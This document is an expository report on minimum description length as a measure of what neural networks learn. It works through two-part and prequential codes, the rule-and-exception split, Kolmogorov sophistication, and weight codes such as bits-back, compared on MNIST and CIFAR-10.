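# Two-part and prequential description length as measures of what a neural network has learned

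## What does it mean to measure learning in bits?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a method of statistical inference that treats learning as data compression. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, summarize it broadly as the idea that the shortest description of some data gives the best explanation of it. A description here is a string of 0s and 1s from which a reader can recover the data exactly, and it must include any model the reader needs to do so. Counting everything in bits puts a model's fit and its complexity, which usually have no common unit, on the same scale.

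Any regularity in data allows a shorter description. If learning means finding regularities, then the bits saved measure how much someone has learned. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats the block 0001, and a single line of code can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print it. In the third, about a fifth of the digits are 1s. The next digit is uncertain, but 0 is more likely, and a code that uses this fact shortens the sequence to roughly 7,200 bits.

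The learner in this report is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the formula does well on a set of examples. In classification, each example pairs an input (such as a picture of a handwritten digit) with a label (the digit it shows). For each input, the network outputs a probability for every possible label.

### A sender, a receiver and the missing labels

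Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, frame the problem as a transmission between two people. Alice has n inputs and their labels. Bob has only the inputs, and Alice must send him the labels without error in as few bits as possible.

Bob is given the inputs because a classifier learns only to predict labels from them, not to predict the inputs themselves. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does not count the bits needed to send the inputs, because that number has nothing to do with what the classifier learned.

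If Alice knows nothing that connects pictures to digits, she can still number all the possible label sequences and send the number of the right one. With n examples and K classes there are K^n sequences, so this method, called the uniform code, takes n log2 K bits, or log2 K bits per label. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training examples in ten classes, so its labels take 60,000 × log2 10 bits, about 199 kbits. To use fewer bits, Alice has to exploit either differences in how common the labels are or, more interestingly, the information the pictures carry about the labels.

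### Why an outcome of probability p costs −log2 p bits

To shorten the message, we can give common labels short codewords and rare labels long ones. But Bob receives one unbroken string and has to know where each codeword ends. A prefix code solves this by never letting one codeword be the beginning of another. The shorter a codeword is, the more strings this rule excludes. If 0 is a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all possible strings.

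A prefix code with codeword lengths l1, l2, l3 and so on exists exactly when the sum of 2^(−l) over all the codewords is at most 1, a condition called the Kraft inequality. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for four symbols. A decoder can split the string 0111100 in only one way, into 0, 111, 10 and 0. The Kraft sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no fifth codeword can be added.

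Those four fractions are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. A codeword of length l therefore corresponds to a probability of 2^(−l), and conversely, an outcome of probability p gets a codeword of −log2 p bits. That number is rarely whole, but if Alice encodes the entire sequence of labels at once, rounding adds at most one bit in total. People who work on MDL therefore ignore rounding and use the ideal number of bits, fractions included, as the code length, without having to construct the actual message.

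Now suppose that Alice and Bob both hold the same model, which gives label y the probability p(y | x) when the input is x. The labels then cost

L = −Σ log2 p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits,

with the sum running over all n examples. A label that the model expected with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, one at 0.5 costs exactly 1 bit, and one at 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. Machine learning has another name for this sum: it is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that the training of a classifier ordinarily tries to reduce. (Software usually reports it as an average per example and in natural logarithms. The unit is then the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) So every drop in training loss is also a drop in the number of bits Alice would need, provided Bob already has the model.

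Two more quantities come out of the same arithmetic. Suppose the four symbols above really do turn up with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The code then spends 1.75 bits per symbol on average, and no prefix code does better. This floor is the entropy of the distribution,

H(P) = Σ p log2(1/p).

When the probabilities are less convenient than these, the best code with whole-bit codewords can average up to one bit more than the entropy.

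A sender who ignored the frequencies and spent 2 bits on every symbol would waste 0.25 bits each time. The waste is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits that someone pays for using a code designed for distribution Q when the data come from P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log2(p/q).

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If pictures and labels come from a fixed source, Alice cannot send the labels in fewer bits, on average, than the entropy that remains in them once the pictures are known. For example, if a scrawl could be a 4 or a 9, sending its label takes some bits on average under any model.

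### Why the model has to go on the bill

The sum above assumed that Bob has the model, and he doesn't. Alice trained it on the labels that he is waiting for.

If the code length left out the model, it would not measure learning. Alice could use her labels to build a lookup table (a predictor that stores input-label pairs and has no basis for predicting the labels of unseen inputs), have it assign probability 1 to every correct label, and get a code length of zero. Grünwald points out that once the data are known, anyone can design a code that encodes the observed sequence as "1" and has no codeword for any other sequence. Compression is therefore meaningful only if sender and receiver fix the code before either of them has seen the data. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, already counted the description of the distribution as part of the message length,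 because the receiver "has no a priori knowledge of the distribution".

Alice and Bob can agree in advance on a family of models, such as all the settings of the weights in a network of a given design. But a family is not a code, as Yang and colleagues point out, because the Kraft inequality applies to one distribution at a time. For example, a family might consist of two bent coins, one landing heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. Whichever side comes up on a single toss, one of the coins gave it probability 0.8, so with hindsight the toss could have been encoded in only 0.32 bits. No code can be that short for both sides, because 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, which is more than the Kraft inequality allows. Scaling the two numbers down until they add up to 1 leaves 0.5 for each side, so the toss takes 1 bit to encode, 0.68 bits more than with hindsight.

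This excess is the regret. For given data, the regret of a code is its code length minus the code length under whichever member of the family fits those data best:

regret = −log2 P̄(data) − min [−log2 P(data)],

where P̄ is the distribution behind the code and the minimum runs over the family. A universal code is a single code, fixed in advance, whose regret grows more slowly than the number of examples, whichever member of the family turns out to be best. Per example, the price of not knowing the model beforehand then shrinks towards nothing.

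Grünwald's example has nine coins, whose probabilities of heads are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. To send Bob a sequence of tosses, Alice can first name the coin that fits best, which takes log2 9, or 3.17 bits, and then encode the tosses using that coin's probabilities. For 10,000 tosses with exactly 2,000 heads, the message takes 3.17 + 7,219 bits. The extra 3.17 bits, called the regret, stay the same however long the sequence gets. A message that names a model and then uses it is a two-part code, which is one kind of universal code. Another kind averages the probabilities that all nine coins give to the data, and it is never longer than the two-part code if the weights in the average match the code for the names. A third, the prequential code, encodes each label using a model trained only on the labels already sent, so Bob can rebuild the model himself.

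The regret can be very large for neural networks. As in the two-coin case, we can build a code for any family by taking the probability that the best-fitting member gives each possible data set and dividing it by the sum of these probabilities over all data sets. Shtarkov showed in 1987 that the logarithm of this sum is the smallest worst-case regret that any code can achieve. Suppose a family contains a perfect fit for every possible labelling of the n training inputs. Each of the K^n labellings then contributes 1 to the sum, so the regret is n log2 K bits, which is the length of the uniform code, and the code that minimises worst-case regret compresses nothing. To compress labels with large networks, a code has to favour some labellings over others, by giving some weights shorter descriptions or by relying on what the training procedure tends to find.

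### Where the principle comes from

The idea has several independent origins. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, wanted to predict how a very long sequence of symbols continues. In one of his models, the prior probability of a sequence depended on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer, print it. Kolmogorov and Chaitin each developed the related notion of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence. Vitányi's *A General System for Machine Learning* explains that Solomonoff found one universal distribution that can replace any computable prior and lead to almost the same predictions. This distribution can't be computed, so practical MDL gives up some generality and uses more limited description methods whose lengths can be computed.

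Wallace and Boulton came to the subject from taxonomy. Their program SNOB, written for a computer at the University of Sydney, sorted things into classes, and they proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the shortest record of all the measurements. The record describes each class, names the class of each thing, and lists how each thing deviates from its class average. More detailed class descriptions take more space but shorten the list of deviations, and the best classification minimizes the total length. Their approach became known as minimum message length. In his talk *A Brief History of MML*, Wallace (2003) said that others had taken the first steps before him and that he learned of their work only some years later.

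The name MDL comes from Rissanen's *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978). He observed that the number of digits needed to write down a time series depends on the model assumed for it. Minimizing that number gives both the parameter values and the model's structure, such as how many parameters it should have. Ordinary maximum likelihood cannot settle the structure, because a bigger model always fits at least as well. According to Grünwald, Rissanen was inspired by Kolmogorov's work and Akaike's criterion for model selection, and did not know of Solomonoff's paper at the time.

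The prequential code also has roots in statistics. Dawid (1984) proposed the prequential approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. The name combines "predictive" and "sequential". The approach judges a method by how it forecasts each observation from the earlier ones, so no observation contributes to its own forecast, as the tutorial abstract *Prequential Analysis* stresses. Rissanen introduced codes of this kind into MDL, also in 1984, and Hinton and van Camp applied description length to neural networks in 1993.

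Grünwald describes MDL as a strategy for limited data that makes no claim about how simple the world is. This is his answer to the common complaint that preferring short descriptions is naive because the world is complicated. As the data grow, MDL will select more and more complex models if they shorten the total description. Rissanen went further and refused to assume that any true distribution lies behind the data. He defined noise as whatever still takes bits to describe once the model is given, so some of what counts as noise today may count as structure under a better model.

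### A rule or a store of answers

A network that labels every training example correctly may have learned something about how people draw a 7, in which case it will recognize new 7s too. Or it may have stored the 60,000 answers, much as a lookup table would. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because ordinary image-classification networks reach 100% accuracy on their training data even when the labels are random, a 2017 finding by Zhang and colleagues that Blier and Ollivier cite.

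Random labels contain no rule to find, and they can rarely be compressed much, because there are far fewer short messages than label sequences. For 60,000 random ten-class labels, the chance that any code chosen beforehand saves more than 21 of the 199,000 bits is below one in a million. A network that fits those labels has compressed nothing, yet its perfect training accuracy may match that of a network that learned to read digits.

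Testing on new examples would identify a pure lookup table, but most networks of interest presumably combine rules with stored answers. A network can learn a rule that covers most of the digits and store the odd ones that the rule gets wrong, and the percentage of correct answers does not show how much of each it contains. Description length at least offers a common unit, since a regularity shortens the message for every example it covers, whereas each stored answer adds bits of its own. It remains unclear how far a count of bits can separate the structure a real network has learned from the data it has stored.

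## How does a two-part code separate a rule from memorized exceptions?

A two-part code charges for a rule and for the cases that the rule gets wrong, and adds up the charges. Alice first describes a model M and then describes the data D with the model's help. She chooses the model that makes the sum smallest:

L(D) = min over M of [L(M) + L(D | M)].

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data to someone who already has the model.

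### A rule with twenty exceptions

Suppose Alice has 1,000 examples with binary labels. If she lists the labels one by one, she sends a table of 1,000 bits, the same length as the uniform code.

Now suppose she finds a rule that predicts 980 of the labels correctly. She and Bob agreed beforehand on a numbered list of 2^30 rules, about a billion, so she can name this one in 30 bits. Bob applies it to his inputs, but he doesn't know which 20 predictions to flip. Alice tells him how many exceptions there are, a number between 0 and 1,000, which takes log2 1,001 or about 10 bits. Then she tells him where they are. There are C(1000, 20) ways to choose 20 positions out of 1,000, a number with 42 digits, and naming the right choice takes log2 C(1000, 20), or 138 bits. The whole message takes

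30 + 10 + 138 = 178 bits,

which is 822 bits less than the table.

The positions cost almost 7 bits per exception, whereas a label in the table costs only 1. Storing a case as an exception is therefore expensive, and the rule is worth having only because exceptions are rare. At an exception rate of 2%, the positions cost on average

0.02 log2(1/0.02) + 0.98 log2(1/0.98) = 0.14 bits per label.

The rule saves the other 0.86 bits, so it repays its 30 bits after about 35 examples. (Sending the number of exceptions delays this a little. With one exception among 41 labels, the message takes 40.8 bits.)

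Before that point Alice should send the table, even if the rule has made no mistakes, because about a thousand of the billion rules would fit any 20 labels perfectly by luck.

If the 1,000 labels are random, the rule gets about 500 of them wrong. Listing the positions of these exceptions then takes 995 bits, and the whole message takes 1,035, which is 35 more than the table. If Alice searches the whole list for the best rule, and the rules' predictions are unrelated to one another, that rule will have about 405 exceptions, so it will be right almost 60% of the time. The message will still take about 1,008 bits, which is more than the table, because a 30-bit rule saves bits only if it has 390 exceptions or fewer. The 30 bits needed to name the rule roughly cancel what Alice can gain by trying a billion rules and keeping the one that happens to fit best.

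Some of the exceptions may follow a further rule. Suppose 15 of the original 20 share a feature, and Alice can add a 25-bit clause that covers them without causing new errors. Five exceptions remain, and the message shrinks from 178 to 108 bits. If a clause of the same length fixed only three exceptions, it would shorten the list by 17 bits, less than the clause adds, so Alice would leave those three on the list. A 25-bit clause shortens the message only if it fixes at least five exceptions.

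Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, applied a two-part code to decision trees, which sort examples into groups by testing one attribute at a time. Their message describes the tree, the usual label in each group, and the exceptions. One of their examples is a table of 14 Saturday mornings, with the weather as input and a label for whether the morning suits some unspecified activity. A tree with five groups predicts all 14 labels correctly. It takes 18.2 bits to describe, and another 5.6 bits to encode the fact that no group contains an exception. The total of 23.8 bits is more than the 14 bits needed to send the labels directly, so the tree doesn't shorten the message. Under their code, no tree that tests any attribute does, and they conclude that the best guess for a new morning is the more common label.

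A decision tree can also be a lookup table. If it splits on the row number, it puts each morning in its own group and makes no mistakes. In Quinlan and Rivest's code, this split adds 27 bits, plus the bits needed to name the attribute, and saves at most 14 bits.

### Why no code can compress random labels

In the example, random labels defeated one list of rules. Blier and Ollivier prove by counting that they defeat every code.

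There are 2^1000 possible sequences of 1,000 binary labels. Take any whole number δ and count the messages shorter than 1,000 − δ bits:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(999−δ) = 2^(1000−δ) − 1.

Bob must recover the labels exactly, so each message can stand for only one sequence. Fewer than one sequence in 2^δ can therefore have a message that saves more than δ bits. When the labels are random, all sequences are equally likely, so the chance of saving that much is below 2^(−δ). Blier and Ollivier show in the same way that the code length for n random labels in K classes is at least n log2 K − δ − 1 bits with probability at least 1 − 2^(−δ).

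The proof holds however Bob decodes the message, even if he uses the inputs and runs a neural network of any size. Blier and Ollivier count all the programs for a fixed computer, so their bound also covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

Suppose a network fits 1,000 random labels perfectly. Anyone who has the network and the inputs can reproduce the labels, so a description of the network is a message that encodes them. By the count above, this description almost certainly takes close to 1,000 bits or more. The network has stored the table of labels in some form. It cannot have found structure in them, because a regularity that saved more than a few bits would have made the message shorter.

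By the same count, a large saving is strong evidence of structure. If Alice and Bob fixed their code in advance and the labels were random, the probability of her saving 822 bits would be below 2^(−822).

Blier and Ollivier also show the contrast on MNIST. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units to minimize the combined code length of the weights and the labels. With the true labels, the total was shorter than the uniform code, and the weights accounted for half of it. With random labels, the total ended up the same length as the uniform code, and the weights contained no information.

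### One total, several splits

In that experiment the random labels ended up entirely in the data part. In principle, a message that stored them all in the model part could have been just as short. The same freedom exists in the example with 1,000 labels:

| What Alice sends | Model part (bits) | Data part (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, then every label | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
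| The table as a model, then nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The rule, then its exceptions | 30 | 148 | 178 |
| The rule with its exceptions written in, then nothing | 178 | 0 | 178 |

We can describe the table as a very long model that makes no mistakes, or as an empty model with 1,000 exceptions. Bob receives the same information in the same number of bits either way. Alice can also list the 20 exceptions after the rule or make them part of it ("apply the rule, except in these cases"). The 10 bits for the number of exceptions could count as part of the model or part of the exceptions.

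We can therefore be much more certain of the total message length than of how it divides between the rule and the exceptions. Any code that works gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible message, and the counting argument shows how unlikely a large saving would be without structure. But the table is consistent with Alice having found either 30 or 178 bits of structure.

A neural network's weights can hold both a rule and its exceptions, with nothing to mark which part is which. If a network predicts every label and its weights take 178 bits to describe, we know the labels have structure, but not how many of the 178 bits describe that structure rather than exceptions.

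In *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Vereshchagin and Shen show that bits can always be moved from the data part to the model part. Suppose the model narrows the data down to a set of possible sequences, and the data part specifies which one is correct. Alice can cut the set into 2^s equal pieces and add the index of the piece that contains the data to the model. The model part then grows by about s bits and the data part shrinks by s. In the example, adding 50 bits to the model part takes 50 bits off the data part, so the total hardly changes.

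Moving bits back into the data part isn't always possible, because it requires a simpler model that fits equally well. Vereshchagin and Shen therefore recommend choosing the larger set when two descriptions have the same total length. The larger set keeps more of the bits in the data part, and Alice can always convert it into a smaller one.

### How algorithmic statistics draws the line

Kolmogorov proposed a way to study this trade-off in the 1970s, but he published only a short abstract about it, for a 1974 talk to the Moscow Mathematical Society. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) translates and discusses the abstract. Such ideas grew into the field of algorithmic statistics.

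In this approach, a model for a sequence x is a finite set S that contains x. Alice describes the set and then gives the position of x in a list of its members, so the message takes K(S) + log2 |S| bits, where K(S) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the set and |S| is the number of its members. For the 1,000 labels, S can be the set of all label sequences that differ from the rule's predictions in exactly 20 places. Bob can construct this set from the rule and the number 20, which together take 40 bits. The set has C(1000, 20) members, so identifying the right one takes 138 bits.

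The Kolmogorov structure function gives the shortest possible data part when the model may take at most R bits:

h(R) = min { log2 |S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ R }.

Suppose that no description of the 1,000 labels is shorter than 178 bits and no simpler rule helps. If R is too small to state the rule, Alice can do little better than use the set of all possible sequences, and h(R) is about 1,000. At R = 40 she can state the rule, and h(R) drops to 138. Each further bit in the model halves the set and shortens the data part by one bit, until at R = 178 the set contains only x. The total, R + h(R), falls to 178 at R = 40 and stays there.

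Every model along this level stretch gives a message of the minimum length. Grünwald and Vitányi call the shortest program for such a set an algorithmic sufficient statistic, since the data part contains only accidental detail. The shortest of these programs is the minimal sufficient statistic. In the example, it consists of the rule and the number of exceptions, while the data part gives their positions. The set that contains only x, at the far end of the stretch, gives an equally short message, but Semenov and colleagues call it "too specific" because it includes random peculiarities of x in the model.

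Sophistication, which Koppel named in 1988, is essentially the length of the minimal sufficient statistic. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) explains it as the number of bits in a near-minimal program that must be "interesting code" rather than "algorithmically random data". The sophistication of Alice's labels is about 40 bits.

For random labels, the simplest sufficient model is the set of all possible sequences, so the sophistication is close to zero. It is also close to zero for a sequence of 1,000 zeros, because a short program can print it. Sophistication is high only when the regularities take a long program to describe.

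Random labels also show why we need the preference for simple models. Their total description length stays at about 1,000 bits from the empty model to the complete table. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a method that minimizes only the total may choose the table and overfit as badly as maximum likelihood does. Minimizing the total rules out memorization only if we also choose the shortest model among those that tie.

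The data part must also be patternless. If 15 of the 20 exceptions shared a feature, as in the earlier variation, the shortest message would be under 178 bits, and the feature would belong in the model.

Some sequences can't be usefully split into a rule and exceptions. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that for some sequences, the only good models are, roughly, the set of all sequences of the same length, pieces of that set, and the sequence itself. Everything in the shortest description of such a sequence then counts as part of the model. They also prove that a program using random choices is very unlikely to produce such a sequence, so these sequences may matter little in practice.

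### Why nobody can compute the split

To know that a description of some data is the shortest, we would have to check every shorter program. Some of these run forever, and no general method can tell us which, so we may find shorter descriptions but can't in general know that we have reached the shortest. Semenov and colleagues apply this to coin tosses. The claim that a particular record of tosses has no short description can be refuted by finding one, but it can't be proved.

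Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point to an even stricter limit, due to Chaitin. In any given formal system there is a number L such that no proof can show that a particular string has Kolmogorov complexity above L. Sophistication can't be much larger than Kolmogorov complexity, so the same limit applies to it. On typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models encode terabytes. So even if a network had learned a million bits of structure in this sense, nobody could prove it. (Finzi and colleagues' own measure, epiplexity, keeps the division into model and data but limits the observer's computing time.)

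Sophistication is also harder to approximate than Kolmogorov complexity, for which any compression program gives an upper bound. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) observes that approximating sophistication requires a search over possible models and, for each model, over ways to specify the data. Bauwens (2010) shows in *m-sophistication* that for two variants of the measure, no algorithm can approach the true value steadily from above or from below, even if we allow a large error.

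Kolmogorov complexity is exact only up to a constant, so definitions of sophistication accept any message within a few bits of the shortest. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that a small change in this allowance can also change the value drastically. With 41 labels and one exception, for example, the rule's message is only 0.2 bits shorter than the table's, and its model part takes about 35 bits, including the bits for the number of exceptions. If we allow one bit of slack, the empty model is acceptable too, and the model part drops to zero bits.

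*Two problems for sophistication* (2015) argues that many of the proposed definitions of sophistication are unsound and that it may be impossible to measure it objectively.

### The choice of description language

The rule in the example takes 30 bits only because Alice and Bob agreed on a particular list. In another language it might take 300. The message for 1,000 labels would then take 448 bits, still far below 1,000, but it would take about 350 examples, instead of 35, before using the rule shortened the message. With 100 examples, the rule would give a shorter message than the table in the first language but not in the second.

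Such disagreements are limited for general programming languages. Alice can always send a translator first, so the Kolmogorov complexities of a string in two languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the choice of language is a problem only for short sequences. It suggests adding prior knowledge to the front of the data, which makes a short sequence part of a long one.

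I think this reassurance applies better to the total than to the split.

A constant that is negligible compared with a total of millions of bits can still be larger than a 30-bit rule. *Algorithmic Statistics* similarly warns that the logarithmic error terms in the theory may outweigh everything else when the data are very regular.

Researchers choose the description language and the code lengths it assigns. Quinlan and Rivest note that this amounts to choosing prior probabilities, since a shorter description gives a model a higher prior probability. They also warn that a wasteful code for decision trees leads to trees that are too small, while a wasteful code for exceptions leads to trees that are too large.

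Quinlan and Rivest's own experiments seem to include a case where the code left regularities among the exceptions that could have helped predict new cases. They built decision trees from two-thirds of each of six data sets and tested them on the rest. On two of the sets, Endgame and Prob-Disj, their trees made more errors than those of an established method, C4 (17.9% against 13.6%, and 20.5% against 14.9%). They suspected that their code had made these trees too small. When they counted every bit of the data part twice, which gave the tree part less relative weight, the trees more than doubled in size and the error rates fell to 11.5% and 13.5%.

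## How many bits does it take to describe a network's weights?

Alice could name her rule in 30 bits because she and Bob shared a numbered list of rules. If the rule is a trained neural network, she has to tell Bob its weights, and there may be millions of them. The number of bits this takes depends heavily on how she encodes them.

### From 32 bits per weight to a few hundred numbers

Computers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit number, so a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits to send. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training examples in ten classes, and the uniform code sends all their labels in 166,000 bits. The weights alone would take almost 200 times as many bits as the labels.

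Most of those bits make no difference to the predictions. Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Quantization rounds the others to a small set of values, so Alice only has to say which value each weight takes. Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018) report in *Minimal Random Code Learning* that a method called Deep Compression shrinks LeNet-5, a small image network trained on MNIST, from 1,720 kilobytes to 44 and raises its test error only from 0.7% to 0.8%. Deep Compression prunes, quantizes and then gives common values short codewords. But 44 kilobytes is about 350 kbits, still more than the 199 kbits the uniform code takes for the MNIST labels.

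Alice can also restrict the training itself. She and Bob use a shared random seed to generate a starting point θ0 and a matrix A, and she trains only the few numbers in a vector φ:

θ = θ0 + Aφ.

Bob can generate θ0 and A himself, so Alice sends only φ. Li and colleagues had found that 290 numbers are enough for a LeNet to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. Blier and Ollivier calculate that these numbers take 9,280 bits at 32 bits each. On CIFAR-10, the network needs 2,900 numbers, or 92,800 bits, to reach 70% accuracy.

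These figures leave out the bits needed to correct the labels that the network gets wrong. If it gets 10% of the MNIST training labels wrong, listing their positions and correct values takes about 47 kbits, five times as much as the weights. The total of roughly 56 kbits is still far less than the uniform code needs.

The 32 bits per number are wasteful too. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, train the numbers in φ together with a short list of values that they may take. With d numbers and L permitted values, the model part takes at most about

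d × H + L × (16 + log2 d) + 2 bits,

where H is the entropy of the values' frequencies. The middle term pays for the list of values and for how often each occurs. If 290 numbers could make do with seven values, they would take less than 1,000 bits. A harder task needs a longer φ, so the length of this code depends on what the network had to learn as well as on how it stores numbers.

### Getting bits back from uncertain weights

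With all these codes, Alice sends one exact setting of the weights, although many nearby settings would usually predict the labels just as well. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, showed how she can choose one of these settings without the choice adding to the description length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with introducing the idea in 1990.

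Suppose Alice and Bob agree on 1,024 possible values for a weight, so that naming one takes 10 bits. After training, Alice finds that 256 of them work equally well. She chooses among them using the next 8 bits of another file that she needs to send Bob, which are enough to single out one value in 256. Bob uses the weight to decode the labels. With the labels, he can run the same training procedure as Alice and find the same 256 values. He sees which one she sent and reads off the 8 bits of the file. Alice sent 10 bits and Bob recovered 8 bits of the other file, so the weight itself took 2 bits. If only one value had worked, the weight would have taken all 10.

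The general version uses probability distributions. Before training, Alice and Bob agree on a prior P for each weight. Training produces a posterior Q, which is narrow for weights that need precise values and wide for the others. Alice uses random bits to draw a value w from Q, rounded to some very fine tolerance t, and encodes it using the prior. This takes

−log2 t − log2 P(w) bits.

She then encodes the labels with the help of the weights she drew. Once Bob has decoded the labels and reconstructed Q, he can recover the random bits that went into drawing w. There are

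−log2 t − log2 Q(w)

of them, and Alice subtracts them from her costs. The tolerance t cancels, so it doesn't matter how finely she rounds. What remains is log2 Q(w)/P(w), and its average over the values she might have drawn is the KL divergence between Q and P. With the average cost of the labels added, the length of the variational code is

L = KL(Q‖P) + E[−Σ log2 p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)],

where w now stands for all the weights together and the average E runs over settings drawn from Q.

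This explains why uncertain weights are cheap. Let the prior for a weight be a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Q be a Gaussian with the same mean. If Q has a standard deviation of 0.01, the weight takes 5.9 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it takes 0.46 bits, and with 1 it takes none, because Q is then the same as the prior. In general,

KL = log2(σP/σQ) + [σQ² − σP² + (μQ − μP)²] / (2σP² ln 2),

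where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. Making a precise weight twice as precise adds about one bit. The noise in an imprecise weight disturbs the predictions, though, and makes the labels more expensive. Training therefore has to find the point where another bit of precision would save less than a bit on the labels.

The variational code is never shorter than a Bayesian code that averages the predictions of all weight settings under the prior. The two codes have equal length only if Q is the exact Bayesian posterior. That posterior is too complicated to compute for a real network, so researchers usually give each weight an independent Gaussian. Hinton and van Camp point out that this overestimates the information in the weights if their errors are correlated, for instance if two weights can change without harm as long as they change together.

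Bob needs the labels to reconstruct Q, so Alice gets her bits back only if she sends the labels too. Havasi and colleagues found a way to send the weights alone using nearly the same net number of bits. Alice and Bob generate the same long list of random weight settings from the prior. Among the first 2^KL settings, Alice can usually find one that looks like a sample from Q, and she sends its position, which takes about KL bits. The list for a whole network would be far too long to search, so Havasi and colleagues split the weights into blocks. For LeNet-5 they allowed 20 bits per block, which means about a million candidates.

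They compressed LeNet-5 to 1.52 kilobytes, or about 12 kbits, with a test error of 0.96%. If the network makes errors at the same rate on the training set, listing them adds about 6.5 kbits, and the total of 19 kbits is a tenth of the uniform code. On CIFAR-10, their smallest version of VGG-16, a much larger network, took 135 kilobytes, more than six times the uniform code.

### The codes compared on MNIST and CIFAR-10

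In 2018, Blier and Ollivier compared the codes then available. The figures for the three explicit weight codes come from other researchers' networks and count only the weights, so the full messages would be longer.

| Code | MNIST (kbits) | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kbits) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| 32 bits per weight | > 8,600 | 98.4% | > 428,000 | 92.9% |
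| Pruning and quantization | > 400 | 98.4% | > 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | > 9.28 | 90% | > 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |

The variational figures come from the paper's main table. Its text and appendix instead give 24.1 kbits and 95.5% accuracy for MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy for CIFAR-10. With either set of figures, the variational code takes about an eighth as many bits as the uniform code to send the MNIST labels, even counting the bits for the weights.

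With these codes, the CIFAR-10 networks that predicted well took far more bits than the labels, and only networks that predicted badly compressed them. Good image classifiers can still compress their training labels, since the prequential code, which never sends the weights, took 45.3 kbits with a network that reached 93.3% accuracy.

The variational code's poor result surprised Blier and Ollivier, since variational training minimizes this code length. They suggest that the training may not have found the best Q, that independent Gaussians may be too crude, or that even the exact Bayesian code may be long. They doubt that the prior was the cause, because several priors gave similar results.

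### Random labels and a weight cost of zero

Blier and Ollivier used this variational code in their experiment with random MNIST labels, in which the weights ended up holding no information. The network was large enough to store the labels, but storing a random label in the weights takes at least as many bits on average as sending it directly. Storing the labels therefore could not shorten the code, so training moved Q back to the prior and the KL term fell to zero.

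The result is informative because the same code did compress the true labels. Using zero bits for the weights doesn't by itself show that the data contain no structure, as Hinton and van Camp had discovered in their first test. They trained a network with 521 weights to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from only 105 examples. When the training objective counted all the bits needed to describe the weights from the start, the network soon ignored its inputs and predicted the average for every molecule. To prevent this, they counted only 5% of those bits at first and raised the share in steps to 100%.

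On 420 new molecules, the squared error of Hinton and van Camp's best network was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average, compared with 0.967 with no penalty on the weights and 0.317 with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Yet a network that ignored its inputs still had the shortest total description, which they called a "serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights. Their best network had found a regularity that held for new molecules, but either the code for the weights was too wasteful or there were too few training examples for that regularity to shorten the total description.

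### Why the cost grows with the size of the network

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, consider a network with billions of weights that has trained on only a few examples. It must have a short description, since Alice can send the random seed for the starting weights, the training procedure and the examples. But its weights are still mostly random numbers, with few zeros to prune and no simple pattern. Quantization can't go very far either before the predictions change. The best methods for language models get down to 4 bits per weight or slightly less, and at that rate a billion weights take 4 billion bits, whether the network has read a page or a library. (The requential code that Qiu and colleagues propose avoids this by describing the model through its training.)

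Weight codes also use bits to describe differences that don't affect what the network computes. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that classical MDL theory assumes that each setting of the weights gives a different distribution, which is false for neural networks. The network from the random-label experiment has 200 units in each hidden layer. Alice can reorder them without changing the function the network computes, as long as she moves their connections too. A code that sends each weight in its place also sends this arbitrary order, which wastes log2 200!, or 1,245 bits, per layer.

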